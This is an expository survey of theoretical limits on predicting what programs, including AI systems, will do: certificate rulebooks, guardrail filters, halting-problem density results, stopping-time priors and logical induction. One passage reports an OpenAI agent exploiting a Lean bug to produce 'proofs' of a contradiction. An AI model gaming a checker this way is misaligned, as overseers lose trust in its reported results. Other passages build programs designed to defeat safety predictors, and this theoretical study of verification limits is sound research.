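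Pérez-Acle also works out when evidence can confirm that a program belongs to a category defined by visible behaviour. An algorithm must be able to list a collection of finite records such that a program belongs to the category exactly when its behaviour begins with one of them. "Opens the safe" qualifies because once a record shows the safe open, nothing the program does later can change that. "Never opens the safe" fails because the program could still open it after any finite record, and "answers every customer" fails because a finite record covers only finitely many customers. The Rice–Shapiro theorem gives a similar condition for properties of the functions that programs compute, and Pérez-Acle transfers it to visible actions.

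If a rule about program behaviour permits some programs and forbids others, as with the properties in Rice's theorem, one of those two groups includes the program that does nothing visible. No method can confirm every program in that group without wrongly confirming some outside it. So no such rule can have both a complete method for confirming that programs are permitted and a complete method for confirming that they are forbidden.

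Pérez-Acle advises people who write rules to require something that a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before acting. Such a rule can be confirmed on any particular input, but a program can keep it by publishing the statement and still open the safe afterwards. If the rule has to hold on every possible input, it can no longer be confirmed, for the same reason as the rule about customers.

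### How much a rulebook leaves out

A rulebook of permitted programs is *sound* if it never certifies a program that breaks the rule. The last section described, for any sound rulebook, a safe program that the rulebook doesn't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one, so a sound rulebook can't certify it. It consists of the rulebook's checker plus a fixed amount of code for searching, acting and referring to itself. In any standard programming language, a sound rulebook of n bits therefore omits a safe program of about n bits.

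Pérez-Acle built these programs for four simple rulebooks whose checkers were 64 to 409 characters long. The extra code took 938 to 949 characters, so each program was much longer than the checker it defeated, but that would be negligible next to a large rulebook. None of the rulebooks certified its program, and none of the programs opened the safe in 100,000 steps, as the proof requires.

The preprint extends the result to the rule about answering customers, but its program for that case searches all certificates before answering anyone. The search never ends, so nobody gets an answer and the program breaks the rule. An easy fix is to search only the first n certificates when customer n arrives, and answer if the search finds nothing.

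A sound rulebook omits infinitely many safe programs. If it omitted only finitely many, adding them would make it complete, which is impossible. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a similar result for filters on the output of language models. If no algorithm can decide which outputs a policy permits, under the theorem's assumptions every filter that blocks all forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. A filter that blocks everything is also sound, so soundness alone doesn't make a filter useful.

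There are infinitely many hard cases, but Pérez-Acle's experiments suggest that they are rare among randomly generated programs. A program can be hard to predict without being designed to defeat a particular rulebook. One example is the Goldbach program from the last section, which goes through the even numbers (4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5 and so on) and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes.

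Pérez-Acle tested the program with limits from 10 to 1,000,000 steps. At the longest limit it had checked every even number up to 2,000,004, and the safe was still closed. The tests can catch some programs of this type. One based on the false claim that every square is below one million opened the safe at step 1,001. But mathematicians have verified Goldbach's conjecture up to 4 × 10^18, so a test would have to run far longer than these did to find anything new.

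An exact predictor for the Goldbach program would have to settle the conjecture. So would a predictor that estimates the program's probability of harm to within less than one half, because that probability is either 0 or 1. An abstaining predictor can output "don't know". If the conjecture is false, running the program for long enough will produce a counterexample, which is a certificate that the program is unsafe. If the conjecture is true, a certificate of safety would have to contain a proof of the conjecture or something equivalent, and nobody knows whether such a proof exists.

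In practice a gatekeeper needs only rules that admit the programs people have a right to run and exclude every forbidden one, not a verdict on every program. Such rules may be easy to write if the required programs have a simple, recognisable form, but they are impossible to write if they must admit every safe program. The Linux kernel's verifier for extension programs, for example, admits only programs that it can prove safe.

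Crude rulebooks can reject many safe machines even where undecidability plays no part. Pérez-Acle examined all machines of a certain kind with three, four and five states, which an algorithm can classify exactly. A rulebook that admitted only machines with no way of opening the safe never admitted an unsafe one. It admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

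Abstaining predictors also depend on their certificate checkers being correct. The claim "this checker never accepts a bad certificate" is another "never" claim about a program. Kang and Kim give examples from Lean, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs. Version 4.32.1 fixed a bug that let Lean accept invalid proofs. People had found the bug with the help of an OpenAI model. Version 4.34.0 fixed three more, one of which an OpenAI agent had used to produce two different "proofs" of a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a checker with such a bug could certify any program as safe. The remedies are to check certificates again with an independent program, prove the checker correct in another system, or keep it small enough for people to read.

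### Accurate systems that people trust

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2026) consider AI systems that may abstain. They call a system *accurate* if it never makes a false claim, and *trusted* if a group of people assume that it is accurate. A system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that a system that is both accurate and trusted cannot have human-level reasoning.

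The proof uses a program G built around the system, A. In the simplest version, A always stops and makes no random choices. G runs A on the question of whether G always stops. If A outputs "yes", G loops for ever, and otherwise G stops at once. An accurate A can't output "yes", because G would then loop and the answer would be false. So G stops, and anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove this in a few lines, but A itself can only abstain. If A might run for ever, Panigrahy and Sharan have G check a finished log of A's run instead of calling A. They also prove a version about whether a program ever enters a harmful state, provided that A always stops and doesn't enter one itself.

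G resembles Pérez-Acle's program that searches for its own certificate, but the comparison with humans is new. This comparison seems weaker than the name "human-level" suggests, because the human proof assumes that A is accurate, and a second system, B, could give the same proof from the same assumption. People can also be in A's position. Suppose a program asks Alice whether it will stop, then loops for ever if she says yes and stops if she doesn't. If Alice never makes false claims, she can't say that it stops, but a friend who trusts her can. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is superior in general. In reply to the suggestion of improving A, they point out that the improved system would have its own version of G, but the same would be true of Alice.

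The human proof also relies on trusting that A is accurate. If A is inaccurate and outputs "yes" about G, G loops for ever and the people who "proved" otherwise are wrong.

Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also speculate that programs which call the AI system judging them may be plausible once such systems are general-purpose. An AI agent that reviews code could well receive a script that calls the same agent. But the theorem requires a script that also does the opposite of whatever the agent predicts, and usually only an adversary would write one.

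Panigrahy and Sharan's last theorem combines a margin of error, randomness and abstention. It concerns a system that always stops and answers "halts", "does not halt" or "don't know", possibly at random. If the system outputs "halts" with some positive probability p, the program's own probability of halting must lie within 0.25 of p, and similarly for "does not halt". They call this calibration, but it is much stricter than the usual requirement because it applies to each program separately rather than to forecasts taken together.

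A program can defeat such a system by running it many times on the program's own text and estimating whether it outputs "halts" more than half the time. The program loops for ever if it does and stops if it doesn't. Unless p is exactly one half, the program then has at least a 99% chance of doing the opposite of the system's more likely answer. If p is exactly one half, the comparison will probably never finish, so the program rarely halts and the system is wrong again. The only remaining case is that the system never outputs "halts", and then the program halts with probability at least 99%. Making the comparison more reliable extends the argument to any margin below one half, the same threshold as for HaltHarm.

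The theorem as stated is slightly stronger than this, since it has the system abstain with certainty. The proof rules out "halts", but the definition would still let the system wrongly output "does not halt" up to about a quarter of the time.

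## Predictors that are right about most programs

The programs that defeat a predictor in the impossibility proofs are usually written for that purpose, so it might be possible to predict nearly all the others. Whether it is depends on how we count programs. Because there are infinitely many, the usual method is to take all programs up to some size, find the share that has a property, and follow that share as the size grows. If the share approaches a limit, that limit is the property's *density*. A property with density one can still fail infinitely often. For example, only 1,000 of the first million whole numbers are perfect squares, and the share keeps falling towards zero, so non-squares have density one even though there are infinitely many squares.

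### Machines that fall off the tape

Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, describe an abstaining predictor that answers the halting problem for a density-one set of Turing machines. The result first appeared in 2006. Their machines have a tape with a leftmost square that extends infinitely to the right. Each square holds 0 or 1, and the machine starts on the leftmost square with 0s everywhere. If it tries to move left from that square, it falls off the tape and the computation ends. This doesn't count as halting, because a machine halts only by entering a special halt state.

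A machine with n ordinary states has a table of 2n instructions, one for each combination of a state and a symbol. Each instruction gives the next state (n ordinary ones or the halt state), the symbol to write and the direction to move, so there are 4(n + 1) possible instructions and (4(n + 1))^(2n) possible tables. With two ordinary states, that makes 20,736 machines.

Some of these machines are easy to predict because no instruction in the table leads to the halt state, so they can never halt. Each of their instructions has only 4n possibilities, and their share of all n-state machines is therefore

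(4n)^(2n) / (4(n + 1))^(2n) = (n / (n + 1))^(2n) = [(1 − 1/(n + 1))^n]².

The expression in square brackets approaches 1/e as n grows, so the share approaches 1/e², or about 13.5%. The share is 19.8% for two states and 14.9% for ten.

The full predictor runs the machine until it halts, falls off the tape or enters a state for the second time, and outputs "halts", "doesn't halt" or "don't know" respectively. This takes at most n steps, and the answers are always correct.

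"Don't know" becomes rare because, as the number of states grows, the share of machines that fall off the edge before repeating a state approaches 100%. In a machine whose table is filled in at random, each instruction is equally likely to move it left or right. As long as the machine keeps entering new states, it reads instructions it has never used, so its position changes like a random walk. Half of all machines fall off at the first step, and a theorem of George Pólya's implies that a random walk starting at the edge eventually falls off with probability 1. We can therefore choose a number of steps k within which the walk almost certainly falls off. With k fixed, a machine with enough states will almost certainly not repeat a state within k steps, so it almost certainly falls off first.

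The share of "don't know" answers falls slowly as machines gain states. A random walk still has about an 8% chance of being on the tape after 100 steps, and a random machine with 10,000 states typically repeats a state after a hundred steps or so. By a rough calculation, the predictor therefore answers "don't know" for about 8% of machines of this size. Reducing that share to 1% would take tens of millions of states.

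The theorem is correct, but it's mostly a fact about machines that stop working almost at once. The same fact makes harder questions decidable for almost every machine. Hamkins and Miasnikov show that one of these is whether a machine halts on only finitely many inputs, because almost every machine falls off the tape after reading a small part of its input.

The argument fails if the tape is endless in both directions, because there is no edge. It would work on a two-dimensional grid without edges if one broken square ended the computation, since a random walk in two dimensions also reaches any given square eventually. On the ordinary two-way tape, the 13.5% of machines that have no route to the halt state are still predictable, but Hamkins and Miasnikov ask whether any predictor can answer for a majority. In *Report on Generic Case Complexity*, Gilman, Miasnikov and colleagues (2007) wrote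 that they didn't know whether the density-one result holds there. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) still listed the question as open in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, and no solution seems to have appeared since.

Even with a one-way tape, slightly changing which machines we count can reverse the result. *On the Generic Undecidability of the Halting Problem for Normalized Turing Machines* (Rybalov, 2017) considers only machines whose early states can't lead to states with large numbers. Every Turing machine has an equivalent of this kind, so the restriction doesn't reduce what the machines can compute. But a random machine of this kind is likely to return soon to a state it has already been in, so the random-walk argument fails. Rybalov proves that no abstaining predictor answers for a set of these machines with density one, whichever kind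 of tape they have.

Some other undecidable problems are easy on most instances for better reasons. In the Post correspondence problem, we receive a list of pairs of words and must determine whether some sequence of pairs, with repetition allowed, spells the same text when we join the first words as when we join the second words. In the first pair of any such sequence, one word must be the beginning of the other, so Gilman and colleagues' predictor answers "no" if no pair on the list has this property. For lists of 20 pairs of random words of up to 20 letters from a two-letter alphabet, it leaves less than 0.1% of cases unanswered, and this share falls exponentially as the lists and words get longer.

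For halting, Alexander Rybalov proved in 2007 that the share of machines left unanswered can't shrink exponentially, whichever tape the machines use. This is because any small machine can be hidden in a larger one by adding states that it never enters, and the share of n-state machines that contain a given small machine in this way falls only like a power of n. *Generic complexity of undecidable problems* (Myasnikov and Rybalov, 2008) proves an analogue of Rice's theorem for this stricter standard of exponential convergence.

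### How the language changes the answer

Programming languages give similar results. Hamkins and Miasnikov point out that if we count every text as a C++ program, even one with syntax errors, almost every program is trivial because it doesn't compile. Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, calls this "an anomaly stealing the result". He invents a language, SpaciousC++, in which a program runs as ordinary C++ if the first half of its text consists of spaces, and otherwise halts immediately. Any C++ program can be rewritten in SpaciousC++, but a predictor that only counts spaces would be right about almost every SpaciousC++ program.

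Comments cause a similar problem, since Valmari proves that almost all long C++ programs contain some. In a language whose compiler ignores everything after the end of the program, most long texts are short programs followed by junk. For programs without input, a table of answers for all programs up to a large enough length can then cover any share below 100%. Valmari excludes comments and considers C++ programs together with their input files. He shows that any abstaining predictor then leaves a positive share of cases unanswered at every sufficiently large size, though the share may depend on the predictor.

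*Universality and Almost Decidability* (Calude and Desfontaines, 2015) gives two artificial languages, both with numbers as programs, to show that the choice of language can completely determine whether a predictor can be right about most programs. In the first, the number y² runs program y of some ordinary language, and any number that isn't a square halts at once. A predictor that answers "halts" for non-squares and "don't know" for squares therefore answers for a set of density one.

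In the second language, every odd number is a copy of program 1, every number divisible by 2 but not by 4 is a copy of program 2, every number divisible by 4 but not by 8 is a copy of program 3, and so on. Copies of program m therefore make up a 1/2^m share of all numbers. An abstaining predictor that answered for a set of density one would have to answer for at least one copy of every program. We could then find out whether program m halts by giving the predictor copies of m until it answered for one of them. This would solve the halting problem, so no such predictor exists. Rybalov generalises this technique, known as cloning, in *Generically undecidable and hard problems*.

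*Asymptotic density, immunity, and randomness* (Astor, 2014) shows that any infinite confirmable set of programs has density one under some computable renumbering. So if a predictor can answer for infinitely many programs, however unusual they are, we can renumber the programs so that it answers for almost all of them. Astor therefore proposes four versions of "computable on almost all inputs" that don't depend on the numbering. Under all four, the halting problem and every non-trivial behavioural property are still not computable.

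### Languages that waste no space

A less drastic remedy is to exclude languages that waste space. In the language of squares, every program is twice as long as the original, and in the language of copies the length grows exponentially. In an *optimal language*, programs are at most a constant number of bits longer than in any other language. One way to make such a language is to begin each program with a header that names a language and write the rest in that language. The header has the same length for every program in a given language, so it adds only a constant.

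The exact definition uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program in a given language that prints a given string of bits. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because there are only enough short programs to print a small fraction of the possible results. A language is optimal if every string's complexity in it exceeds the string's complexity in any other language by at most a constant, which may depend on the other language but not on the string.

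Bienvenu and colleagues take the programs to be strings of bits without input, and fix an optimal language. For an algorithm A, let ε_n(A) be the share of programs of at most n bits for which A gives the wrong answer, or no answer, to the halting question. Their Theorem 3.1 has four parts:

- For every A, there is a positive number below which ε_n(A) never falls once n is large enough.
- There is also one positive threshold, the same for all algorithms, that ε_n(A) exceeds for infinitely many n, whatever A is.
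- For any tolerance above zero, some algorithm has an ε_n(A) below it for infinitely many n.
- If the algorithm must never be wrong, the third part is true in some optimal languages and false in others.

Others had proved much of this earlier under different conditions. Nancy Lynch studied abstaining predictors in 1974 and found that unnatural numberings could produce almost any result, so she too needed a condition like optimality. Schindelhauer and Jakoby showed in 1999 that, in certain languages, the error share of each *erring predictor* (one that always answers but is sometimes wrong) stays above some positive number. In 2005, Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler found a threshold common to all such predictors. Bienvenu and colleagues derive these results from one fact about Kolmogorov complexity.

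H_n is the number of programs of at most n bits that halt. Anyone who knows n and H_n can run all programs of at most n bits side by side until H_n of them have halted, and the rest will never halt. They can then list the outputs of the halted programs and pick a string that isn't on the list, which must have complexity above n. If a program much shorter than n bits could compute H_n from n, a slightly longer program, still under n bits, could print that string, which is a contradiction. So computing H_n takes about n bits of information, even for someone who knows n.

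If a predictor A failed on too few programs, we could use it to describe H_n in too few bits. Suppose A fails on at most 2^(n−d) of the programs of at most n bits. We run A on all of them until it has answered for all but 2^(n−d), and count how many times it answered "halts". This count differs from H_n by at most about 2^(n−d), so we can correct it with about n − d further bits. The text of A, a few bits for the number d, and those n − d bits together describe H_n. Any description of H_n needs about n bits or more, so d can't be much greater than the length of A. The share of programs on which A fails therefore can't be much smaller than 1/2^(length of A), which proves the first part.

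The second part uses the sizes n whose binary digits begin with the text of A. Every algorithm has infinitely many such sizes. At these sizes A can be read off from n, so its text doesn't have to be specified separately, and the limit on d is the same for all algorithms.

The proof puts only a very weak lower limit on errors. For a predictor whose text is 1,000 bits long, the first part guarantees an error share of around 1/2^1000, which is too small to notice. The threshold in the second part doesn't depend on the predictor, but it does depend on the language, and there are optimal languages in which it is as small as we like. For example, we can modify an optimal language by putting 20 zeros in front of every program and making every string that doesn't begin with 20 zeros halt at once. Programs are only 20 bits longer, so the language is still optimal. In this language, a predictor that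 always answers "halts" is right about all but one in a million programs. The theorem therefore rules out error rates that approach zero as programs get longer, but it allows a rate of one in a million at every size.

The third part relies on the share of programs that halt. In an optimal language, this share never settles to a limit as program size grows, and no algorithm can approximate it ever more closely. Suppose the highest level to which it keeps returning is 40%. Then it exceeds 39.9% at infinitely many sizes, and we can find such sizes by running programs. At each such size, the predictor waits until 39.9% of the programs have halted, then answers "halts" for these and "runs forever" for the others. At large sizes the share rarely gets far above 40%, so few of the others will halt later. This predictor exists, but we don't know how to write it, because it has to include the 39.9%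 figure, which no algorithm can compute.

### Certain answers and good guesses

The predictor in the third part guesses that the slow programs will run for ever. An abstaining predictor isn't allowed to guess, and the fourth part shows that its success depends on further details of the language. In some optimal languages, the halting programs of each length come first in alphabetical order. If we know that between 39.9% and 40.1% of the programs of some length halt, we can be certain that the first 39.9% halt and the last 59.9% don't, which leaves only 0.2% undecided. Bienvenu and colleagues repeat this for the next shorter lengths until the predictor has answered for nearly all programs up to that size.

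This fails in what Bienvenu and colleagues call "effectively optimal" languages, such as the header language above. For these languages, an algorithm that always finishes can translate programs from any other language, again adding only a constant number of bits. For each string x, there is a program that searches for a description of x less than half as long as x, and halts if it finds one. Each of these programs is longer than its x by the same number of bits, so together they make up a fixed positive share of all programs. Almost all of them run for ever, because very few strings have such short descriptions. Among strings of 100 bits, fewer than one in 10^15 has one.

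For any string, a program can search for a description less than half as long as the string and halt only if it finds one. Nearly all long strings have no such description, so nearly all of these programs run for ever. A predictor that may abstain but never errs can answer "runs for ever" for only finitely many of them. If it did so for infinitely many, a short program could find and print the first string of more than N bits whose search program gets this answer. For large N, that short program would itself be a description less than half as long as the string, so the predictor would have been wrong. The predictor must therefore abstain on nearly all of these programs at every sufficiently large length. A predictor that is allowed to err can answer "runs for ever" each time and will almost never be wrong.

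In this example, nearly every answer is easy to guess, but almost none can be established with certainty. Someone who needs a guarantee about each program therefore learns little from a predictor's low error rate, and a high rate of "don't know" doesn't show that good guesses are impossible.

Tossing coins doesn't remove the limits on error. Suppose that a predictor can make random choices, and let its error share be the probability that it fails on a randomly chosen program. Bienvenu and colleagues show that the first two parts of the theorem still hold. If we add up the predictor's probabilities of answering "halts" over all programs of at most n bits, the total is an estimate of H_n, and the rest of the proof is the same. (Random choices can help in one respect. If a predictor uses a single series of coin tosses to decide how long to run the programs of each size, then with some positive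 probability its error share will come arbitrarily close to zero at infinitely many sizes. By the first part of the theorem, no deterministic predictor can do this.)

Whether an approximate solution's error rate can be arbitrarily small, as Alfonseca and colleagues say, therefore depends on how we count programs. For machines with a one-way tape, the error rate for predicting halting falls towards zero as the machines get larger. In an optimal language, it can be arbitrarily small at infinitely many sizes, but no predictor keeps it below the common threshold at all large sizes. The same applies to predicting harm in the header language, because a fixed header can turn any program into a version of HaltHarm. Each bit of the header halves the threshold for harm.

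### An experiment with random programs

These theorems are about limits, so they don't show how often a simple test fails on programs of ordinary size. Pérez-Acle measured this for programs in a small language with three registers that each hold a whole number. Its instructions copy numbers, add one, subtract one, compare, jump, publish a number, open the safe or return an answer. He drew 200,000 random programs of each even length from 4 to 24 instructions, 2.2 million in all. Only 1.6% of them were unsafe. He ran each program for a fixed number of steps and counted it as safe if it hadn't opened the safe by then.

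With a limit of 8 steps, the test missed none of the unsafe programs of 4 instructions but 30.2% of those of 24 instructions. The worst figures for the longer tests were:

| Steps run | Largest share of unsafe programs missed, at any length |
|---|---|
| 8 | 30.2% |
| 16 | 2.9% |
| 32 | 0.2% |
| 64 | two programs in the whole experiment |
| 128 or more | none |

Most unsafe programs opened the safe early. The median was between step 2 and step 6 at every length, and even at 24 instructions, 99% had opened it by step 21. The slowest took 123 steps. Pérez-Acle concludes that the programs that make prediction impossible are adversarial, not typical. He also concludes that no fixed limit works for programs of every length, because misses reappear at any limit as programs get longer.

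The figure of zero misses is a little less impressive than it looks. Pérez-Acle couldn't use a time limit to establish the correct answers, so he counted only programs that halted, entered a recognisable loop or could be judged from their text. That rule would have excluded a program that ran for a billion steps without a recognisable pattern and then opened the safe, which is the kind of program a 128-step test would miss.

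The overall error rate is also a poor guide here. A predictor that always answered "safe" would classify 98.4% of these programs correctly but would never catch an unsafe one. The 8-step test missed nearly a third of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, but its error rate over all programs of that length was only about 0.5%.

Running programs for longer didn't help with the rule about the two secret memos. At every limit from 64 steps up, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the programs that kept this rule, depending on their length. Pérez-Acle looked at the programs that the longest tests wrongly rejected and found that they all published the same endless report after either memo, but at different speeds, so one copy was ahead of the other whenever the test stopped.

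### What "most programs" means for AI

Developers make AI systems by choosing a design, training it, and keeping the versions that do well, not by choosing bits at random. The systems that anyone ever builds are finite in number, so they have density zero among all programs. A predictor could therefore be right about a set of programs with density one and wrong about every one of these systems. For example, the predictor for machines with a one-way tape outputs "don't know" for a small share of them, and that share includes every machine that does any lengthy computation.

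The negative theorems don't carry over to AI systems either. In an optimal language, every predictor fails on a positive share of programs, but these may be programs that nobody has a reason to write, such as searches for short descriptions of random strings. Pérez-Acle says that his simulations don't estimate how deployed agents behave, and that sampling programs differently would give different rates.

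A claim about "most AI systems" needs to state where the systems come from, such as one training procedure run from different random starting points. The predictor's error rate then has a clear meaning, and people can estimate it by sampling models from that source and checking the predictions. The estimate applies only while the source stays the same, and developers can change the source by using the predictor to choose between systems.

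Pérez-Acle's 8-step test shows how. Of 10,000 random programs with 24 instructions, about 160 would be unsafe and about 50 of these would pass, so roughly 0.5% of the programs that passed would be unsafe. Suppose a developer generates millions of programs, discards those that fail the test, and keeps the ones that score highest on a task that happens to be easier with the safe open. The test's error rate on random programs is unchanged, but a large share of the programs the developer keeps could be unsafe, even though nobody wrote them to defeat the test.

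## Giving probabilities to what a program will do

As with HaltHarm, a forecast that a program without random choices has a 70% chance of halting reflects how much the forecaster has worked out. This is *logical uncertainty*, uncertainty about something that already follows from what one knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains it with the example of a computer whose algorithm we know but whose output we don't. We may be missing an input, such as the result of a coin toss, which we can learn only by observation. But if the computer is working out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, there is nothing left to observe, and we can find the answer only by calculating.

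We can score forecasts of what a program will do as we score weather forecasts. Suppose a forecaster is given 1,000 claims of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7", about digits they haven't calculated, and 100 of the claims are true. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), averaged over all the claims, with lower scores being better. Forecasting 10% every time scores 0.09, forecasting 0% scores 0.10 and forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Someone who calculates all the digits scores 0. The 10% forecast is the best that anyone can do without calculating or finding a pattern, even though each claim was already either true or false.

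We can score a forecast that a program will halt within a million steps by running the program. We can score a forecast that it will ever halt only once it halts or somebody proves that it won't, and for some programs neither will happen. A forecaster's record on the second question will therefore always have gaps, and the missing cases tend to be the hard ones.

### Weighting the possible stopping times

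A program that has already run for a very long time seems unlikely to stop. In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* (2008), Calude and Stay try to make this precise with a *prior*, a set of probabilities chosen before running the program. They assign a probability to each number of steps the program might take before it stops. These probabilities can't all be equal, because infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1.

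Calude and Stay assume only that an algorithm can compute the prior over stopping times. The probabilities add up to 1, so the total for times later than T shrinks towards zero as T grows. An algorithm can therefore find a T for which the prior probability of stopping later is below, say, one in a million. The predictor runs the program for T steps and answers "never halts" if it is still running.

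Calude and Dumitrescu (2018), in *A probabilistic anytime algorithm for the halting problem*, build such a prior from the programs themselves. (We can interrupt an anytime algorithm at any moment, and its answers improve the longer it runs.) They number the programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. If program x stops after t steps, it adds 2^(−x)/t to the weight of time t. A program that never stops adds nothing. They then divide each weight by the total, which they call Υ, to get probabilities.

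Υ is computable even though it depends on which programs halt. If program x is still running after a million steps, it can add at most 2^(−x) divided by a million to Υ, whether or not it halts later. We can therefore find Υ to within about a millionth by running the first few dozen programs for a million steps each.

To apply the stopping rule, we choose an error limit of 1/M and compute a time by which programs with at least 1 − 1/M of the total weight have stopped. We run the given program for that long and answer "never halts" if it hasn't stopped. For example, suppose Υ is 0.1 in some language and we accept an error of 1%. Programs that take more than 1,000 steps together add less than 0.001 (1% of 0.1) to Υ, so 1,000 steps are enough for a program of any length.

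This result looks surprisingly good mainly because of the weights. Program x gets a weight of at most 2^(−x), so in this example all the programs after the twentieth together have less than 1/100,000 of the probability. The algorithm could be wrong about every one of them that halts after step 1,000, and the guarantee would still hold.

The guarantee also covers only programs that halt. Suppose a source produces 10,000 programs, of which 9,990 halt, and 1% of those that halt run past the limit first. The algorithm will answer "never halts" for about 100 programs that halt and for the 10 that don't, so about nine in ten of these answers will be wrong. To know how far to trust a "never halts" answer, we also need to know what share of programs run for ever.

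Calude and Dumitrescu concede in *A statistical anytime algorithm for the Halting Problem* (2020) that the choice of prior can be "rather subjective and hard to substantiate", and they use a sample instead. Their algorithm collects N programs that halt, sorts their running times from shortest to longest and takes one near the end of the list as the limit. To be 99% confident that at most 0.5% of halting programs exceed the limit, one version needs about 2.30 million programs and uses the running time in position 2.29 million. The running time in that position could be an enormous number of steps. The 0.5% applies only to programs drawn in the same way as the sample. One proposed method of collecting the sample runs many programs side by side and keeps those that stop within a feasible time, which leaves out the slow programs that the limit is supposed to allow for.

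Calude and Stay have another argument, which doesn't need a prior over times. If an N-bit program stops after t steps, then "run this program and count its steps" describes t in little more than N bits. If t is greater than about 2^(2N), it has about 2N binary digits or more, and very few numbers of that length have so short a description. So an N-bit program that is still running after about 2^(2N) steps can stop only at one of those few times. Counting gives the same result, since the 2^N programs of N bits have at most 2^N stopping times between them.

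But this shows that late stopping times are rare, which doesn't mean that few programs stop late. If half of all N-bit programs stopped after 2^(2N) steps, each at a different time, those times would still be a vanishing share of all numbers.

The limit is also far too large to reach in practice. Calude and Stay mention a language in which a program that tests Goldbach's conjecture takes 3,484 bits, so its limit would be more than 10^2,000 steps. Calude and Desfontaines (2015), in *Anytime Algorithms for Non-Ending Computations*, prove that one can't significantly shorten this method's cut-off.

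Calude and Stay add that the result depends on the language. In one language, the one-bit program "1" could test the Riemann hypothesis, and the limit for that program would be very small. Another language could waste a huge number of steps on every instruction. Calude and Stay recommend an "honest" language that doesn't overcount or undercount steps, but they don't define one.

### The busy beaver waiting time

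Bienvenu and colleagues ask how long halting programs take when every program of up to n bits counts equally. They use an optimal language, as in their theorem on error rates. The answer involves the *busy beaver function* BB(n), the largest number of steps that any halting program of at most n bits takes. It outgrows every computable function. If some computable f(n) were always at least as large as BB(n), we could decide whether an n-bit program halts by running it for f(n) steps.

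Suppose we run all programs of up to n bits until only about 1/2^k of them are still running but will eventually halt. Bienvenu and colleagues show that this takes roughly BB(k) steps, up to a logarithmic correction to k. Getting down to one program in a thousand takes about BB(10) steps, and getting down to one in a million takes about BB(20). After BB(n/2) steps, about 2^(n/2) programs that eventually halt will still be running. For n = 100, that is around 10^15 programs.

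The reason is again that H_n, the number of halting programs of up to n bits, takes about n bits to describe. Suppose at most 2^(n−k) of these programs are still running after t steps. We can then find H_n by running all programs of up to n bits for t steps, counting those that have halted, and adding the number that will halt later, which we can write in n − k bits. The remaining k bits or so must come from the description of t. The same is true of any later time, because the same method works with it. So t must be larger than every number we can describe in many fewer than k bits. These numbers include BB(j) for any j somewhat below k, because we can describe BB(j) by naming the slowest halting program of up to j bits.

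Valmari gives the example of a tester that runs every program of size n for up to 9^(9^n) steps. In an optimal language, the theorem on error rates applies even to this tester.

Calude and Dumitrescu can still compute a waiting time because their prior doesn't weight programs equally. No computable prior can match how long equally weighted programs really run. If one did, we could use it to compute, for every n and k, a wait that leaves only about 1/2^k of the programs still to halt. That wait would have to be at least about BB(k), which grows faster than any computable function. So every computable prior underestimates late halting for some program sizes and error limits. The error guarantee is a theorem about the prior, and it applies to programs only if the prior describes how they arise.

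None of this determines what short programs do. In *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, Calude, Dinneen and Shu ran all programs of up to 84 bits in one simple language for 100 instructions each, then proved that every program still running would never halt. So every program of up to 84 bits in that language either halts within 100 instructions or never halts. But 84 bits is only twelve characters, which leaves little room for a program to do anything complicated.

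### Why the laws of probability don't fit

A prior over stopping times uses only one fact about a program, that it is still running. A forecaster who read the program might notice that it is counting down from a thousand, or that it resembles a hundred others that turned out to loop forever. Using this kind of evidence requires assigning probabilities to mathematical claims in general, and philosophers have long doubted whether such assignments can be probabilities.

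The main objection is that probability theory requires *logical omniscience*, meaning certainty about everything that follows from what one already accepts. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", because an implication with a true conclusion is true. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore also be certain about the digit. Likewise, if a program halts, a perfect probabilistic reasoner would already be certain that it does.

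The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. Ian Hacking developed one reply in 1967, which is to apply the law only once somebody has proved the implication. But this doesn't settle what probability to give the digit before the proof, which is the case that matters.

The best-known argument for obeying the laws of probability has a similar difficulty. In the early twentieth century, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a person whose probabilities break the laws will accept a set of bets, called a *Dutch book*, that loses money whatever happens. But Eells pointed out in 1990 that to construct such bets, a bookmaker needs only to know one logical fact that the other person doesn't. Someone who gives a true mathematical claim a probability of 10% will sell a bet on it cheaply and is sure to lose, so by this standard every reasoner with limited computing power is irrational.

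### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, keep the idea of the Dutch book but limit what the bookmaker can do. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30% means that anyone may buy or sell the share for 30 cents. A theorem prover slowly derives the consequences of some axioms and outputs new theorems each day.

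A *trader* is a strategy that decides each day what to buy and sell. It *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed sum while its possible profits grow without limit. "Possible" covers every assignment of true and false to claims that is consistent with the theorems published so far. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits them. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to work out its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The exact meaning of "efficient" isn't crucial, according to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the same idea.

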